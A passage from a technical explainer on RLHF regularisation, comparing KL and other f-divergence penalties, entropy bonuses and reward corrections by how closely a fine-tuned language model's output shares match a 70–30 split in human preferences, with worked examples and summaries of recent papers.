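| 70% | 70% | 70% |
| 80% | 80% | 82.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 100% |

The linear penalty is nearly right when disagreement is mild, so the theorem does not imply that every other regulariser is far off in all cases. But when preferences split 90 to 10, the linear penalty gives the minority response zero probability. The logarithm avoids this because its slope grows without limit near zero, so giving a response a little probability always improves the objective over giving it none.

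A designer who knew all the rewards in advance would gain little by fitting a different regulariser to each prompt, because the fit would require the target probabilities. Calculating those means summing exp(r) over every possible string, and a designer who could do that would already know the target. Xiao and colleagues' solution does not depend on the target probabilities, which they count as a convenience. Evaluating −log π for a response during training requires only the probability that the policy gave it, which the model already calculates as it generates.

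In practice, the same formula for R has to work for many thousands of prompts, and people are evenly divided on some and mostly agree on others. Even with a fixed reward model, this is close to requiring that the formula work for every reward function.

The result also depends on the exponential in the Plackett–Luce model. If people's choices follow another increasing function of reward, the last term of the differential equation changes and the matching regulariser is no longer the logarithm.

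### The link to maximum-entropy reinforcement learning

With both constants at zero, the preference-matching objective is expected reward plus entropy. Reinforcement learning researchers have used such objectives since at least 2008, under the name "maximum-entropy reinforcement learning". *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* (2025) describes the general setting, in which an agent passes through a sequence of states and actions. The optimal policy maximises expected cumulative reward plus an entropy term, which is larger when the policy's actions are more varied.

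The standard version gives entropy an adjustable weight α:

E[r(x,y)] + α · entropy.

Dividing by α shows that the optimum is proportional to exp(r(x,y)/α), which equals the target for every reward function only at α = 1. At any weight, the shares match those from KL-regularised RLHF with a neutral reference model and β = α, so α = 0.1 gives A 99.98% of the time. Removing the reference model therefore fixes one of the two errors of KL-regularised RLHF, but the other remains unless α = 1.

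Xiao and colleagues point out that α is usually tuned to get better reward in practice. They describe their own objective as tuning-free because the theorem fixes the weight at one. But a weight of one is right only if the reward model has learned the right scale. Otherwise the weight has to correct for the error, as β did under the KL penalty. In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues vary the scale by dividing the learned reward by 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The theorem thus replaces a free choice of weight with a condition that can be tested, which is that the reward model predicts the right splits on fresh comparisons.

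The theorem uses the entropy of whole responses, not of the next token. Suppose there are four equally good responses, one beginning with "No" and three beginning with "Yes". The target gives each 25%, so the first token should be "Yes" 75% of the time. Maximising only the first token's entropy would make it "Yes" half the time. If the policy then divided that half evenly among the three "Yes" responses, the whole-response entropy would be 1.242, compared with ln 4 ≈ 1.386 for the target. Whole-response entropy is the sum of the next-token entropies along a response, averaged over responses, so the optimal policy also depends on how much variety each token leaves for the rest of the response.

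Xiao and colleagues also interpret the objective through robust optimisation. An adversary sees the policy and then alters the rewards to hurt it, subject to a budget. If Δ_i is the amount subtracted from the reward of response i, the budget limits the sum of exp(Δ_i). With two responses and a limit of 2, the adversary can subtract more from A only by adding to B. If the policy always gives A, the adversary subtracts ln 2 ≈ 0.693 from A's reward, leaving 0.154, and the increase in B's reward does not help because the policy never produces B.

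Against the 70–30 policy, the adversary does the most damage by subtracting 0.336 from A's reward and adding 0.511 to B's. Both responses then have a reward of 0.511, so shifting probability between them would not raise the expected reward. For any policy, the worst-case reward equals expected reward plus entropy, minus a constant set by the budget, so the preference-matching policy has the highest worst-case reward. Designers who don't care about reproducing preference shares therefore still have a reason to include entropy, but only if errors in the reward resemble this adversary's changes, and actual reward models make many other kinds of errors.

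## Why replacing KL with another divergence does not help

Penalising distance from the reference model helps keep the text fluent, but it can also carry over the reference model's biases, whichever divergence measures that distance. Suppose people like every response to a prompt equally, so the target distribution for that prompt is uniform. Every policy then has the same expected reward, so the penalty alone decides the optimum. Any divergence is smallest when the policy equals the reference model, so the optimum misses the target for at least this reward function unless the reference model is itself uniform.

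### The optimum under an f-divergence

Most of the alternatives that researchers have tried are f-divergences. Write u = π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) for the factor by which the policy multiplies a response's reference probability. For a convex function f with f(1) = 0 that is strictly convex around 1, the f-divergence is

D_f(π‖π_ref) = Σ π_ref(y|x) · f(u).

Choosing f(u) = u log u gives the KL penalty used so far, known in this literature as reverse KL. Choosing f(u) = −log u gives forward KL, KL(π_ref‖π), which averages over the reference model's responses instead of the policy's. The chi-squared divergence here uses f(u) = (u − 1)²/2.

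To find the optimum of E[r(x,y)] − β · D_f(π‖π_ref), differentiate with respect to each response's probability. The derivative of π_ref · f(π/π_ref) is f′(u), so at an optimum that gives every response some probability,

r(x,y) − β · f′(u) = λ

with the same λ for every response to the prompt. Solving for the policy gives

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · (f′)⁻¹((r(x,y) − λ)/β)

where (f′)⁻¹ is the inverse of the derivative and λ takes whatever value makes the probabilities add up to one.

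| Penalty | f(u) | Factor applied to the reference probability |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | u log u | exp((r − λ)/β − 1) |
| Forward KL | −log u | β/(λ − r) |
| Chi-squared | (u − 1)²/2 | 1 + (r − λ)/β |

*f-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) proves the formula when the reference model gives every response positive probability and f′ is invertible and undefined at zero. Chi-squared fails the last condition. Its factor can be negative for a low-reward response, in which case the true optimum gives that response zero probability.

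In the running example, A's reward is 0.847, B's is zero and the reference model gives A 90% of the time. With forward KL and β = 1, λ must satisfy 0.9/(λ − 0.847) + 0.1/λ = 1. This gives λ ≈ 1.800, so A's share is 0.9/0.953, or 94.4%. With chi-squared, λ is the reference model's average reward, 0.763, and A's share is 0.9 × 1.085, or 97.6%. The next table adds results for the other two reference models.

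| Penalty, β = 1 | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 50% | Reference gives A 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse KL | 95.5% | 70.0% | 20.6% |
| Forward KL | 94.4% | 68.3% | 26.5% |
| Chi-squared | 97.6% | 71.2% | 17.6% |

Only reverse KL with the neutral reference model reaches the 70% target. Forward KL and chi-squared come close with that reference model, but they miss by more when people agree more. If 90% of people prefer A, forward KL produces A 82.2% of the time, and chi-squared produces it 100% of the time.

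In the 90% column, no other choice of f or β would help, because A's share cannot drop below its reference value of 90%. Since f is convex, f′ never falls as u rises, so a response with a higher reward gets at least as large a factor.

*EMA Policy Gradient* (2026) shows that the optimum under forward KL is also the optimum under reverse KL for a transformed reward, −β · log(λ − r) plus a constant. In the 90% case, the transformation shrinks the reward gap from 0.847 to 0.636, so forward KL gets slightly closer to the target. But reaching 70% from reference odds of 9 to 1 would take a gap of −1.35, so the penalty would have to make the transformed reward lower for the more popular response.

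### A missing constant in the published formula

In the May 2024 version of their paper, Xiao and colleagues argue that changing the divergence does not remove the bias, but their formula omits λ. They multiply each reference probability by (f′)⁻¹(r/β) and rescale the results to sum to one. This works for reverse KL because λ multiplies every response's probability by the same factor, exp(−λ/β), which rescaling removes.

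For other divergences, the shortcut gives wrong answers. With forward KL, it divides by zero whenever a response has a reward of zero, as B does. With chi-squared, it gives A 94.3% instead of 97.6%, and adding 5 to both rewards changes the answer to 91.1%. Adding the same amount to all the rewards for a prompt cannot change the correct optimum because, as Wu and colleagues point out, λ absorbs that amount.

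Because λ depends on all the responses to a prompt, the odds between two of them can depend on which others are available. This fault does not show up in the shortcut, which omits λ. With forward KL and a reference model that gives all responses equal probability, the odds of A against B are 2.16 to 1 when they are the only two responses. Adding a third response, C, with the same reward as B raises the odds to 2.38 to 1. The target odds are 7 to 3, or 2.33 to 1, in both cases.

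The main conclusion of Xiao and colleagues still holds, since neither the equal-rewards argument nor the 90% bound uses their formula. But their claim that preference collapse occurs under any f-divergence when a response's reference probability goes to zero has exceptions. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) shows that forward KL can give probability to a response that the reference model never produces, provided its reward is higher than that of every response the model does produce. If the reference model always answers B and β = 0.5, the optimum gives A 41% of the time under forward KL and never under reverse KL. A less popular response doesn't meet this reward condition, so forward KL still eliminates a minority view that is absent from the reference model.

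### Which f-divergences match

The equal-rewards argument leaves one possibility open, which is a uniform reference model. The matching theorem for response-dependent regularisers settles which f would work there. Written as a regulariser, the f-divergence penalty is

R(π) = −β · [π_ref(y|x)/π] · f(π/π_ref(y|x)).

To match preferences for every reward function, it must equal −log π + C_1 + C_{2,y}/π, where C_1 is the same for every response and C_{2,y} may vary. Multiply both expressions by −π/π_ref(y|x) and substitute u:

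β · f(u) = u log u + [log π_ref(y|x) − C_1] · u − C_{2,y}/π_ref(y|x).

The left side is the same function for every response, so the coefficient of u on the right must be the same too. C_1 is the same for every response, so π_ref(y|x) must be as well, which makes the reference model uniform.

Since f(1) = 0, the last term must cancel the coefficient of u, which leaves

β · f(u) = u log u + c · (u − 1)

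for some constant c. The average of u − 1 under the reference model is the sum of the policy's probabilities minus the sum of the reference model's, or zero, so the extra term never affects the penalty. What remains is reverse KL towards a uniform distribution with a total weight of one, which is the entropy bonus again. (With only two possible responses, a few other functions also work with a uniform reference model, for the same reason that the original theorem has extra solutions there.)

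Reverse KL is special because it multiplies the reference probabilities by a factor that is exponential in reward, like the choice probabilities in the Plackett–Luce model. A different divergence replaces the exponential with another function of reward but still multiplies it by the reference probabilities.

### What other divergences are good for

Researchers mostly propose other divergences to stop a policy from exploiting errors in the reward model, rather than to match a target distribution. For example, Wu and colleagues discuss a proposal that adds a chi-squared term to KL, giving f(u) = u log u + (u − 1)².

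An example shows why the extra term helps. Suppose the reference model produces a certain bad response once in a million times, and the reward model overrates it by 5 while giving everything else zero. With β = 1, reverse KL makes the bad response about 148 times more likely, because e⁵ ≈ 148. The mixed penalty makes it only about 3 times more likely, since the squared term heavily penalises large increases. With forward KL, the exact optimum produces the bad response about 80% of the time. A real training run might never sample such a rare response, but if it does, forward KL does not prevent the policy from moving towards that optimum.

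The same resistance makes the mixed penalty worse at matching preferences when the reference model is wrong. When the reference model gives A 10% of the time and the target is 70%, the mixed penalty raises A's share only to 12.6%, while reverse KL raises it to 20.6%. The mixed penalty resists large changes whether they correct the reference model or exploit the reward model.

Wu and colleagues also analyse how quickly a policy learns when it collects new comparisons during training. After T rounds, one of their algorithms has a total shortfall that grows only like log T for any f-divergence that meets their conditions. A constant in the bound is 1 for reverse KL, below 1 for the mixed chi-squared penalty and at least 1 for forward KL. In simulations with ten possible actions, the mixed penalty also led to smaller shortfalls than reverse KL. However, they measure each shortfall against the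 optimum for the divergence in use, so a smaller shortfall only shows that the policy is approaching that optimum faster. The optimum itself can still be far from people's preferences.

*Provably Efficient Regularized Online RLHF with Generalized Bilinear Preferences* (Lee, Hong and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar result for preferences that can be circular, where people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. It proves that any strongly convex penalty, meaning one whose curvature stays above some positive minimum, allows fast learning, not just KL. The paper also gives other reasons to replace KL. One is that Tsallis entropy, a measure of spread, can encourage the policy to use only a few responses. This is useful for choosing among actions, but preference matching requires the opposite.

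### Does reverse KL collapse because it is mode-seeking?

People often attribute the loss of variety to the direction of the KL divergence. On this account, reverse KL is "mode-seeking" and settles on one peak (or mode) of a distribution, while forward KL is "mass-covering" and spreads over all of them. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) takes this view and calls forward KL the ideal solution, though one that has to be approximated. *The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) also describes reverse KL as mode-seeking, and argues that a different divergence can produce more diverse reasoning models.

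According to GX-Chen and colleagues, the intuition that reverse and forward KL favour different solutions comes from cases where the model is too simple to fit its target. If a single bell curve has to approximate a distribution with two peaks, minimising reverse KL puts it on one peak, and minimising forward KL stretches it across both. A model flexible enough to represent both peaks can match the target exactly, and that match brings both divergences to zero. Language models are much closer to the flexible case.

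Under a reverse KL penalty, the target is π*, and a flexible policy that reaches it reproduces all its peaks. In the running example, with a neutral reference model and β = 0.1, π* gives B only 0.02% of the time, so a policy that reaches π* does too. GX-Chen and colleagues conclude that the regulariser helps determine the target, along with the rewards, the reference model and β.

One experiment tests this on a toy policy with 100 possible tokens. Two groups of tokens have high rewards, 0.75 and 1.0, and the reference model makes tokens in the lower-reward group about 6.7 times more likely than those in the higher-reward group. The formula for π* predicts that the policy switches its preference to the higher-reward group when β falls below about 0.132. In training with reverse KL, the switch occurred between 0.15 and 0.10, as predicted. Both forward and reverse KL also produced policies with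 two peaks at some values of β.

Responses with equal rewards keep their reference odds under a forward KL penalty, just as they do under reverse KL. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) proves that forward KL multiplies their reference probabilities by the same factor.

GX-Chen and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open language model, to answer with a random integer, either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary KL-regularised runs collapsed to a single answer, usually 1, which the original model already favoured. With equal rewards, the optimum should preserve the original model's odds, which explains why training did not correct the imbalance but not why the other answer disappeared. The training process probably contributed to the collapse.

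The type of KL can matter a great deal for diversity when β is small, although GX-Chen and colleagues say it matters less than β and the relative sizes of the rewards and reference probabilities. With the neutral reference model and β = 0.1, forward KL gives B 5.6% of the time, compared with 0.02% under reverse KL. As β shrinks, B's share falls roughly in proportion to β under forward KL, but exponentially in 1/β under reverse KL. Switching to forward KL may therefore increase variety, but 5.6% is still far below the 30% of people who prefer B.

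That variety does not always help. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares the two directions of KL on mathematics with another small Qwen model and finds that reverse KL works better, probably because forward KL keeps entropy higher than is useful. The comparison measures problem-solving success, for which a correct answer matters more than a range of answers.

Some of the confusion comes from using "forward KL" for two procedures. The first adds a forward KL penalty towards the reference model, which is the objective analysed here. GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have estimated this penalty by accident. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, except in trivial cases, adding this penalty is not equivalent to minimising forward KL from any fixed target. The second procedure chooses a target and then fits the policy to it by forward KL, which amounts to supervised training on samples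 from the target. If the target is π*, a perfect fit reproduces π* with all its biases, so this procedure does not correct a badly chosen target.

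## Aiming at other chosen distributions

For each objective so far, the designer has to solve for the optimum to find the target distribution. A designer can instead choose the target first, then build an objective whose optimum is that distribution.

### A recipe for any target

Let p*(y|x) be the chosen target, and suppose that it gives every response some probability. Pick any positive number τ and use the regulariser

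R = −τ · log π(y|x) + τ · log p*(y|x) − r(x,y).

The last term cancels the reward, so the objective becomes

E[r(x,y) + R] = −τ · E[log π(y|x) − log p*(y|x)] = −τ · KL(π‖p*).

This makes p* the only maximiser. Changing τ rescales the objective without changing the maximiser. If p* gave some string zero probability, log p* would be minus infinity there. A softmax policy gives every string positive probability, so all such policies would score minus infinity and training could not rank them.

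Because the reward cancels, human preferences can affect the policy only through p*. If p* is the preference-matching policy, log p* equals r minus a constant. Up to a constant, τ = 1 then gives R = −log π again, and τ = 2 gives R = −2 log π + r. Both have the same optimum, because τ = 2 doubles both the reward and the entropy bonus in the objective. This is consistent with the theorem that fixes the entropy weight at one, because that theorem covers regularisers that do not depend on the reward, and this one does.

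The recipe is exact, but training needs the value of log p*, up to an additive constant, for each response that the policy generates. A formula such as p* ∝ exp(r) is therefore enough, without summing over all possible strings to normalise it. A mixture of two language models also works, because both models can score any string.

A company that wants its chatbot to answer customers as its best staff do might have transcripts, which are samples from the target, but no formula for the probability of a new answer. Supervised training on the transcripts works here, since fitting a policy by forward KL requires only samples. A designer with a reward formula can score any answer but lacks samples from the target, and *Beyond Mode Collapse* rules out forward KL in that case because sampling from the target is intractable. Some methods generate many responses, keep those with high rewards and train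 the policy to imitate them. GX-Chen and colleagues interpret this filtering as approximating samples from a target.

### Correcting the reward instead

A designer with working code for KL-regularised RLHF can reach the same optimum by changing only the reward. Keep the KL penalty and replace r with

r′(x,y) = β · [r(x,y) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The +β · log π_ref term from the penalty cancels the −β · log π_ref term from the new reward. This leaves β · E[r(x,y) − log π(y|x)], which is β times the preference-matching objective, so the optimum is the target distribution for every positive β.

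In the running example, take β = 0.1 and the reference model that gives A 90% of the time. The corrected reward is 0.095 for A and 0.230 for B, so B now has the higher reward even though fewer people prefer it. Multiplying the reference odds of 9 to 1 by exp(−0.135/0.1), or about 0.26, gives the KL optimum's odds of 7 to 3. Without the correction, A's share would be 99.998%.

For any other full-support target p*, the corrected reward is β · log[p*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan give this formula in a study of how models forget old skills. Their reference model and target mix an old behaviour with a new one in different proportions. The corrected reward is positive for outputs that are less likely under the reference model than under the target, and negative for those that are more likely. With this reward, the KL optimum is exactly the target mixture.

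Some training algorithms break this correction by dividing the rewards by their standard deviation before combining them with the KL penalty. This rescales the log π_ref term in the reward but not the one in the penalty, so the two no longer cancel. Even when they do cancel, the reference model drops out of the objective, which removes both its biases and its help in keeping text fluent.

### Separate weights for entropy and the reference model

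A compromise is to keep some of the reference model's influence without tying it to the entropy bonus. The KL penalty gives both the same weight, β. Replace it with two separate weights, τ for entropy and γ for the reference term:

E[r(x,y)] + τ · entropy + γ · E[log π_ref(y|x)].

Taking τ outside the average turns this into

τ · E[r(x,y)/τ + (γ/τ) · log π_ref(y|x) − log π(y|x)].

This has the same form as the objective in the recipe, so the optimum is

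π(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x)^(γ/τ) · exp(r(x,y)/τ).

In terms of odds,

model odds = (reference odds)^(γ/τ) × (preference odds)^(1/τ).

The designer can now set the two exponents independently. GX-Chen and colleagues derive the same formula, with τ = β + η and γ = β, for a KL penalty of strength β plus an entropy bonus of weight η. The table gives A's share in the running example.

| Objective | τ | γ | Reference gives A 90% | Reference gives A 10% |
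|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF, β = 1 | 1 | 1 | 95.5% | 20.6% |
| Standard RLHF, β = 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 99.998% | 99.8% |
| Same, with twice the entropy weight | 0.2 | 0.1 | 99.5% | 95.8% |
| Entropy only, low weight | 0.1 | 0 | 99.98% | 99.98% |
| Preference matching plus a weak reference term | 1 | 0.1 | 74.4% | 65.2% |
| Preference matching | 1 | 0 | 70% | 70% |

With τ = 1, the preference odds have the correct exponent, and the only remaining error is the factor (reference odds)^γ. For γ = 0.1 and reference odds of 9 to 1, this factor is about 1.25, which raises A's share from 70% to 74.4%.

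A small γ also weakens the reference model's control over fluency. Suppose the reference model makes a nonsense string a million times less probable than a sensible answer, and the reward model scores them equally. Raising that ratio to the power 0.1 leaves the nonsense string only about four times less probable, and there are far more nonsense strings than sensible ones. Unless the reward model excludes nonsense, a designer has to choose between a reference term strong enough to exclude it and one weak enough not to influence opinions.

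### Soft Preference Learning

Slocum and colleagues propose this split under the name Soft Preference Learning. Their theorem on how RLHF amplifies majorities replaces exp(r) with s(y), the share of people who like response y best. If people choose according to the Plackett–Luce model, the optimum with separate weights is

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(γ/τ) · s(y)^(1/τ).

One example from Slocum and colleagues is a multiple-choice question about the best way to reduce income inequality. Suppose 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% better education and training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. With a neutral reference model, the policy recommends the minimum wage 99.996% of the time at τ = 0.1, 81% at τ = 0.5 and 55% at τ = 1, where the other options also match their survey shares. Slocum and colleagues describe τ = 1 as recovering proportional representation,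 but by their corollary the reference model still weights the result, so the shares are exact only if γ = 0 or the reference model is neutral between the options.

The method doesn't need reinforcement learning, because it also works as a variant of DPO with the loss

−log σ( τ · log[π(y_w|x)/π(y_l|x)] − γ · log[π_ref(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)] )

where y_w is the response that the annotator preferred and y_l is the other one. Setting τ = γ = β gives ordinary DPO.

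The optimum can also be obtained by taking the standard RLHF optimum for β = γ, raising every response's probability to the power γ/τ and rescaling. Slocum and colleagues therefore call τ/γ a "global temperature". The usual temperature setting flattens the distribution over each next token separately, which can change how whole responses rank by probability. Suppose a model begins with "No" 40% of the time and then always finishes the same way. The other 60% of the time it begins with "Yes" and continues in one of two ways, with probabilities of 70% and 30%. The most likely response is the first "Yes" answer, at 42%. A token-level temperature of 2 lowers it to 33% and raises the "No" answer to 45%, reversing their order. A global temperature of 2 keeps the order, with the "Yes" answer at 38% and the "No" answer at 37%.

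Slocum and colleagues compared the two kinds of temperature by fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on HH-RLHF, with γ = 0.1 and global temperatures from 1 to 11. They sampled 16 responses to each of 500 prompts and plotted three measures of diversity against three measures of quality. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off than DPO with token-level temperature in all nine combinations. It also did better in six of the nine than DPO with filters that remove unlikely tokens during sampling. Very high global temperatures also lowered quality, but unlike high token-level temperatures, they never produced mostly nonsense.

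When asked for two-sentence stories about a doctor and a close family member, the DPO model often reused the same name for the doctor and the same family relationship. A token-level temperature of 1.4 added variety, but also many strings that aren't words. A global temperature of 2 added a similar amount of variety with much less damage.

The extra variety also helped on hard mathematics problems when the model could make many attempts. With 128 attempts per method on the hardest problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Soft Preference Learning beat standard DPO by 10% and DPO with a higher token-level temperature by 4%. It matched standard DPO's 128-attempt result with only 84 attempts. Standard DPO did best on easy and medium problems, since concentrating on the likeliest approach works well when that approach is usually right.

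On two multiple-choice benchmarks, DPO made the model's stated probabilities less reliable than they were before preference training. Raising the global temperature reversed this, and at high enough temperatures the model was better calibrated than the starting model, with similar accuracy. A model is well calibrated on factual questions if the answers it gives 70% probability are right about 70% of the time. Good calibration of this kind does not show that a model reproduces a 70–30 split in opinion, and none of these experiments compares the model's output shares with people's preference shares.

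The settings that performed well were also far from preference matching. With γ = 0.1, a global temperature of 2 gives τ = 0.2, and in the running example with the 90% reference model, A's share at the optimum is still 99.5%. Reaching τ = 1 takes a global temperature of 10. Slocum and colleagues report that the best results came from settings between standard DPO and τ = 1, and that quality declines as the temperature rises. They note that entropy bonuses elsewhere in reinforcement learning are usually orders of magnitude smaller than theirs.

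### Equal shares for every good response

GX-Chen and colleagues aim at a different distribution. They want every sufficiently good response to be equally likely, and they reach this target by correcting the reward. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a reward threshold and picks an "anchor" response z, the one that the reference model finds most probable among those at or above the threshold. Responses below the threshold keep their reward. Every response at or above it receives

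r(x,z) + β · [log π_ref(z|x) − log π_ref(y|x)].

The second term raises a good response's reward to offset its being less likely than the anchor under the reference model. Putting this reward into the formula for the KL optimum gives every good response the same probability, proportional to π_ref(z|x) · exp(r(x,z)/β). Responses below the threshold keep the same odds relative to one another as under standard RLHF, so the reference model still helps keep bad text unlikely.

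In the running example, the result depends on the threshold. If both A and B count as good, each gets 50%, whichever reference model the designer uses. If only A counts as good, it is its own anchor, so its reward does not change and the optimum is the same as under standard RLHF. No threshold gives the 70–30 split except by coincidence, because MARA discards the differences in reward between good responses. It therefore suits problems with several correct answers better than questions on which opinion is unevenly divided.

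When the task was to answer 1 or 2 at random, nearly all the ordinary runs collapsed to one answer, but many runs with MARA gave both answers about equally often and still learned the required format. During training, the algorithm picks the anchor from each batch of sampled responses, so it never has to search all possible responses.

The gains are smaller on more realistic tasks. GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on real chat prompts with a learned reward model, setting the threshold at an upper percentile of the rewards in each batch. They counted how many functionally different answers the model gave to creative questions.

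| Method | Reward from a second reward model | Distinct answers | Semantic diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 1.17 | 4.01 | 0.220 |
| RLOO, a standard algorithm | 1.28 | 3.88 | 0.192 |
| MARA with reverse KL | 1.45 | 4.14 | 0.186 |
| MARA with forward KL | 1.60 | 4.62 | 0.193 |

The improvement in distinct answers with reverse KL is about one standard error, and neither KL improved semantic diversity over RLOO. The rise in the second model's reward is more encouraging because training did not optimise it.

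In two drug-design tasks, MARA found 4% to 12% more unique high-reward molecules than REINVENT, an established reinforcement learning method, but it did not clearly cover a wider range of molecular structures. A target defined over strings can have this effect because two strings or molecules can count as different even when they are nearly the same.

### Shares proportional to reward

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (January 2026) aims at probabilities proportional to the reward itself. Its method, inverse probability scaling, works with outcomes, such as the final answer to a problem, so different wordings of the same answer can count together. If the policy reaches outcome o with probability p(o), the method replaces the reward r(o) with r(o)/p(o), so rare outcomes earn more each time they occur.

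Taken literally, this objective cannot teach the policy anything. Its expected value is

Σ p(o) · r(o)/p(o) = Σ r(o)

which is the same for every policy that gives all outcomes some probability. Its full gradient is therefore zero, like that of the C_2 term in the matching regulariser.

The method works because it holds the denominator fixed when it computes the gradient. At each step it treats p(o) in r(o)/p(o) as a plain number, then updates that number after the policy has moved. The gradient then becomes

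Σ r(o) · ∇log p(o).

If a softmax with one adjustable score per outcome sets the probabilities, the score for outcome i changes at the rate

r_i − p_i · Σ r_k.

This is zero when p_i = r_i/Σ r_k, so the policy settles where each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward. The paper proves that the process converges to this distribution from any starting point if no reward is negative and at least one is positive.

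Inverse probability scaling has the same gradient as Σ r(o) · log p(o). Maximising this sum is equivalent to minimising forward KL from the reward-proportional distribution to the policy. The method can therefore fit the policy to a chosen target without sampling from that target. It samples from the policy instead, and divides by p(o) to correct for how often the policy produces each sample.

Making probability proportional to reward does not match preferences. In the running example, B's reward is zero, so the method would give A 100%. Adding 1 to both rewards changes A's share to 64.9%, and adding 5 changes it to 53.9%, even though comparisons between responses cannot determine that constant. Using exp(r) as the reward fixes this. The rewards become 7/3 and 1, and the policy settles at 70–30. If A starts at 90%, its score changes at the rate 7/3 − 0.9 × 10/3 ≈ −0.67, so training lowers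 A's share toward 70%.

In practice the algorithm has to estimate p(o), so it samples a group of responses to each prompt, counts how often each outcome appears and divides the reward by that frequency. An outcome then contributes the same total whether it appears once or several times, but it contributes nothing if it doesn't appear. With groups of four, an outcome with a 30% probability is missing from about a quarter of the groups. A plain policy-gradient version of the running example, with rewards of 7/3 and 1, would therefore settle at about 79.5% for A instead of 70%. Larger groups reduce this error.

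The paper's experiments add the method to GRPO, which scores each response relative to the others in its group. On HypoSpace, a benchmark of problems with several valid answers, the authors trained a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model and measured the fraction of valid answers the model found.

| Task | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0% | 43.9% |
| 3D structures | 31.6% | 90.0% |
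| Boolean expressions | 9.5% | 60.7% |

On the causal graphs, groups of 16 gave the best result. Groups of four recovered only 17.6% of the valid answers, barely more than ordinary GRPO. Groups of 32 and 64 did no better than groups of 16, which the paper attributes to unstable updates when a rare outcome gets a very large weight. The algorithm limits those weights by setting a minimum for the estimated probability, but this also weakens the correction.

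These tasks reward every valid answer equally, so the results show better coverage of valid answers but don't test whether the method can match unequal proportions. A grid-navigation task with known, unequal rewards tests this more directly, and there the method cut the distance from the reward-proportional target by about 90% in two dimensions and 30% in four.

The drug-design results are harder to interpret because the comparison with REINVENT depends heavily on the set-up. On one task, the model with inverse probability scaling found 1,478 high-reward molecules, while REINVENT found only one. But when GX-Chen and colleagues ran REINVENT on a task with the same name and reward threshold, it found more than 5,000.

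Counting outcomes also fails when no two are exactly alike. If a group contains 16 different images, each has an estimated probability of 1/16, and dividing every reward by the same number corrects nothing. *Density-Aware Reward Scaling* (Shekhawat, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) replaces the count with a measure of crowding. It represents each outcome as a point in space, adds up how close the other points in the group are, and divides the reward by the total. The designer has to choose the distance at which two outcomes count as similar. The method reduces to ordinary GRPO if that distance is so small that every outcome counts as unique, or so large that they all count as the same.

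Density scaling was tested on a navigation task whose reward has four equally high peaks, so each peak should attract 25% of the policy's final positions. GRPO put all of its final positions on one peak. With density scaling, the shares were 25.4%, 25.2%, 25.8% and 23.6%. The average reward fell from 6.96 with GRPO to 4.59 with density scaling, because GRPO stays near the top of its one peak while the target also includes the lower slopes. The test covers only equal peaks, so it does not show how accurately the method would reproduce a 70–30 split between two peaks.

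## Which choice rules a regulariser can reproduce

The entropy bonus matches preferences only if people choose with probabilities proportional to exp(r). Real choices may not follow this rule, and statisticians also model paired comparisons with other curves, such as the cumulative normal distribution. Matching a different rule requires a different regulariser, which exists only for some rules.

### A proposal that fails

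Xiao and colleagues consider replacing the exponential with any positive, increasing function g, so that a person picks response i with probability

g(r_i) / Σ g(r_j).

The May 2024 version of their paper proposes a matching regulariser for this model:

R(π) = −g⁻¹(π) + C_1 + [G(g⁻¹(π)) + C_2]/π

where g⁻¹ is the inverse of g and G is its integral. If g is the exponential, g⁻¹ is the logarithm and G(g⁻¹(π)) = π, so the formula reduces to −log π plus the usual constants.

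The simplest other case is g(r) = r, with positive rewards. Then g⁻¹(π) = π and G(r) = r²/2. With both constants at zero, the regulariser is −π + π/2 = −π/2, and the designer maximises Σ (π_i r_i − π_i²/2). If every response has positive probability at the optimum, r_i − π_i has the same value λ for all of them, so each response's probability is its reward minus λ.

Suppose A has a reward of 0.7 and B a reward of 0.3. These already add up to one, so λ = 0 and the optimum gives A 70%, as the choice rule requires. If both rewards double, to 1.4 and 0.6, the choice rule still gives A 70%, because it depends only on their ratio. But λ must now be 0.5 for the probabilities to add up to one, so the optimum gives A 90% and B 10%.

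One step of the proof is wrong. The choice rule sets π_i = g(r_i)/S, where S = Σ g(r_j), so r_i = g⁻¹(π_i · S). The proof replaces this with g⁻¹(π_i) + c, where c is the same for every response. That is correct for the exponential, because log(π_i · S) = log π_i + log S. But for g(r) = r, the reward is π_i · S, and adding the same constant to every π_i does not in general give the same result as multiplying by S. The test with rewards 0.7 and 0.3 worked only because they sum to one, which makes S = 1.

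The step is valid only if g⁻¹(πS) = g⁻¹(π) + c(S) for every π and S. Differentiating with respect to π and multiplying by π shows that x · (g⁻¹)′(x) is the same at x = πS as at x = π. It is therefore a constant a, so g⁻¹(x) is a · log x plus a constant, and g(r) is proportional to exp(r/a). The proof therefore works only if g is an exponential, at any scale.

### The symmetry condition

The general claim fails for every R that does not depend on the rewards. With such an R, adding the same amount to every reward does not move the optimum, as with C_1, but it can change the choice rule's prediction. With g(r) = r, adding 0.7 to the rewards 0.7 and 0.3 gives 1.4 and 1.0, and the predicted probability of A falls from 70% to 58.3%. The optimum is the same in both cases, so it must differ from the prediction in at least one of them.

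There is a stronger test, which also applies when the regulariser depends on the whole distribution and not just on one response's probability. Write Ω(π) for the total that the regulariser adds to expected reward. For the regularisers considered so far, Ω(π) = Σ π_i R_i(π_i). Let W(r) be the highest score that any policy can reach:

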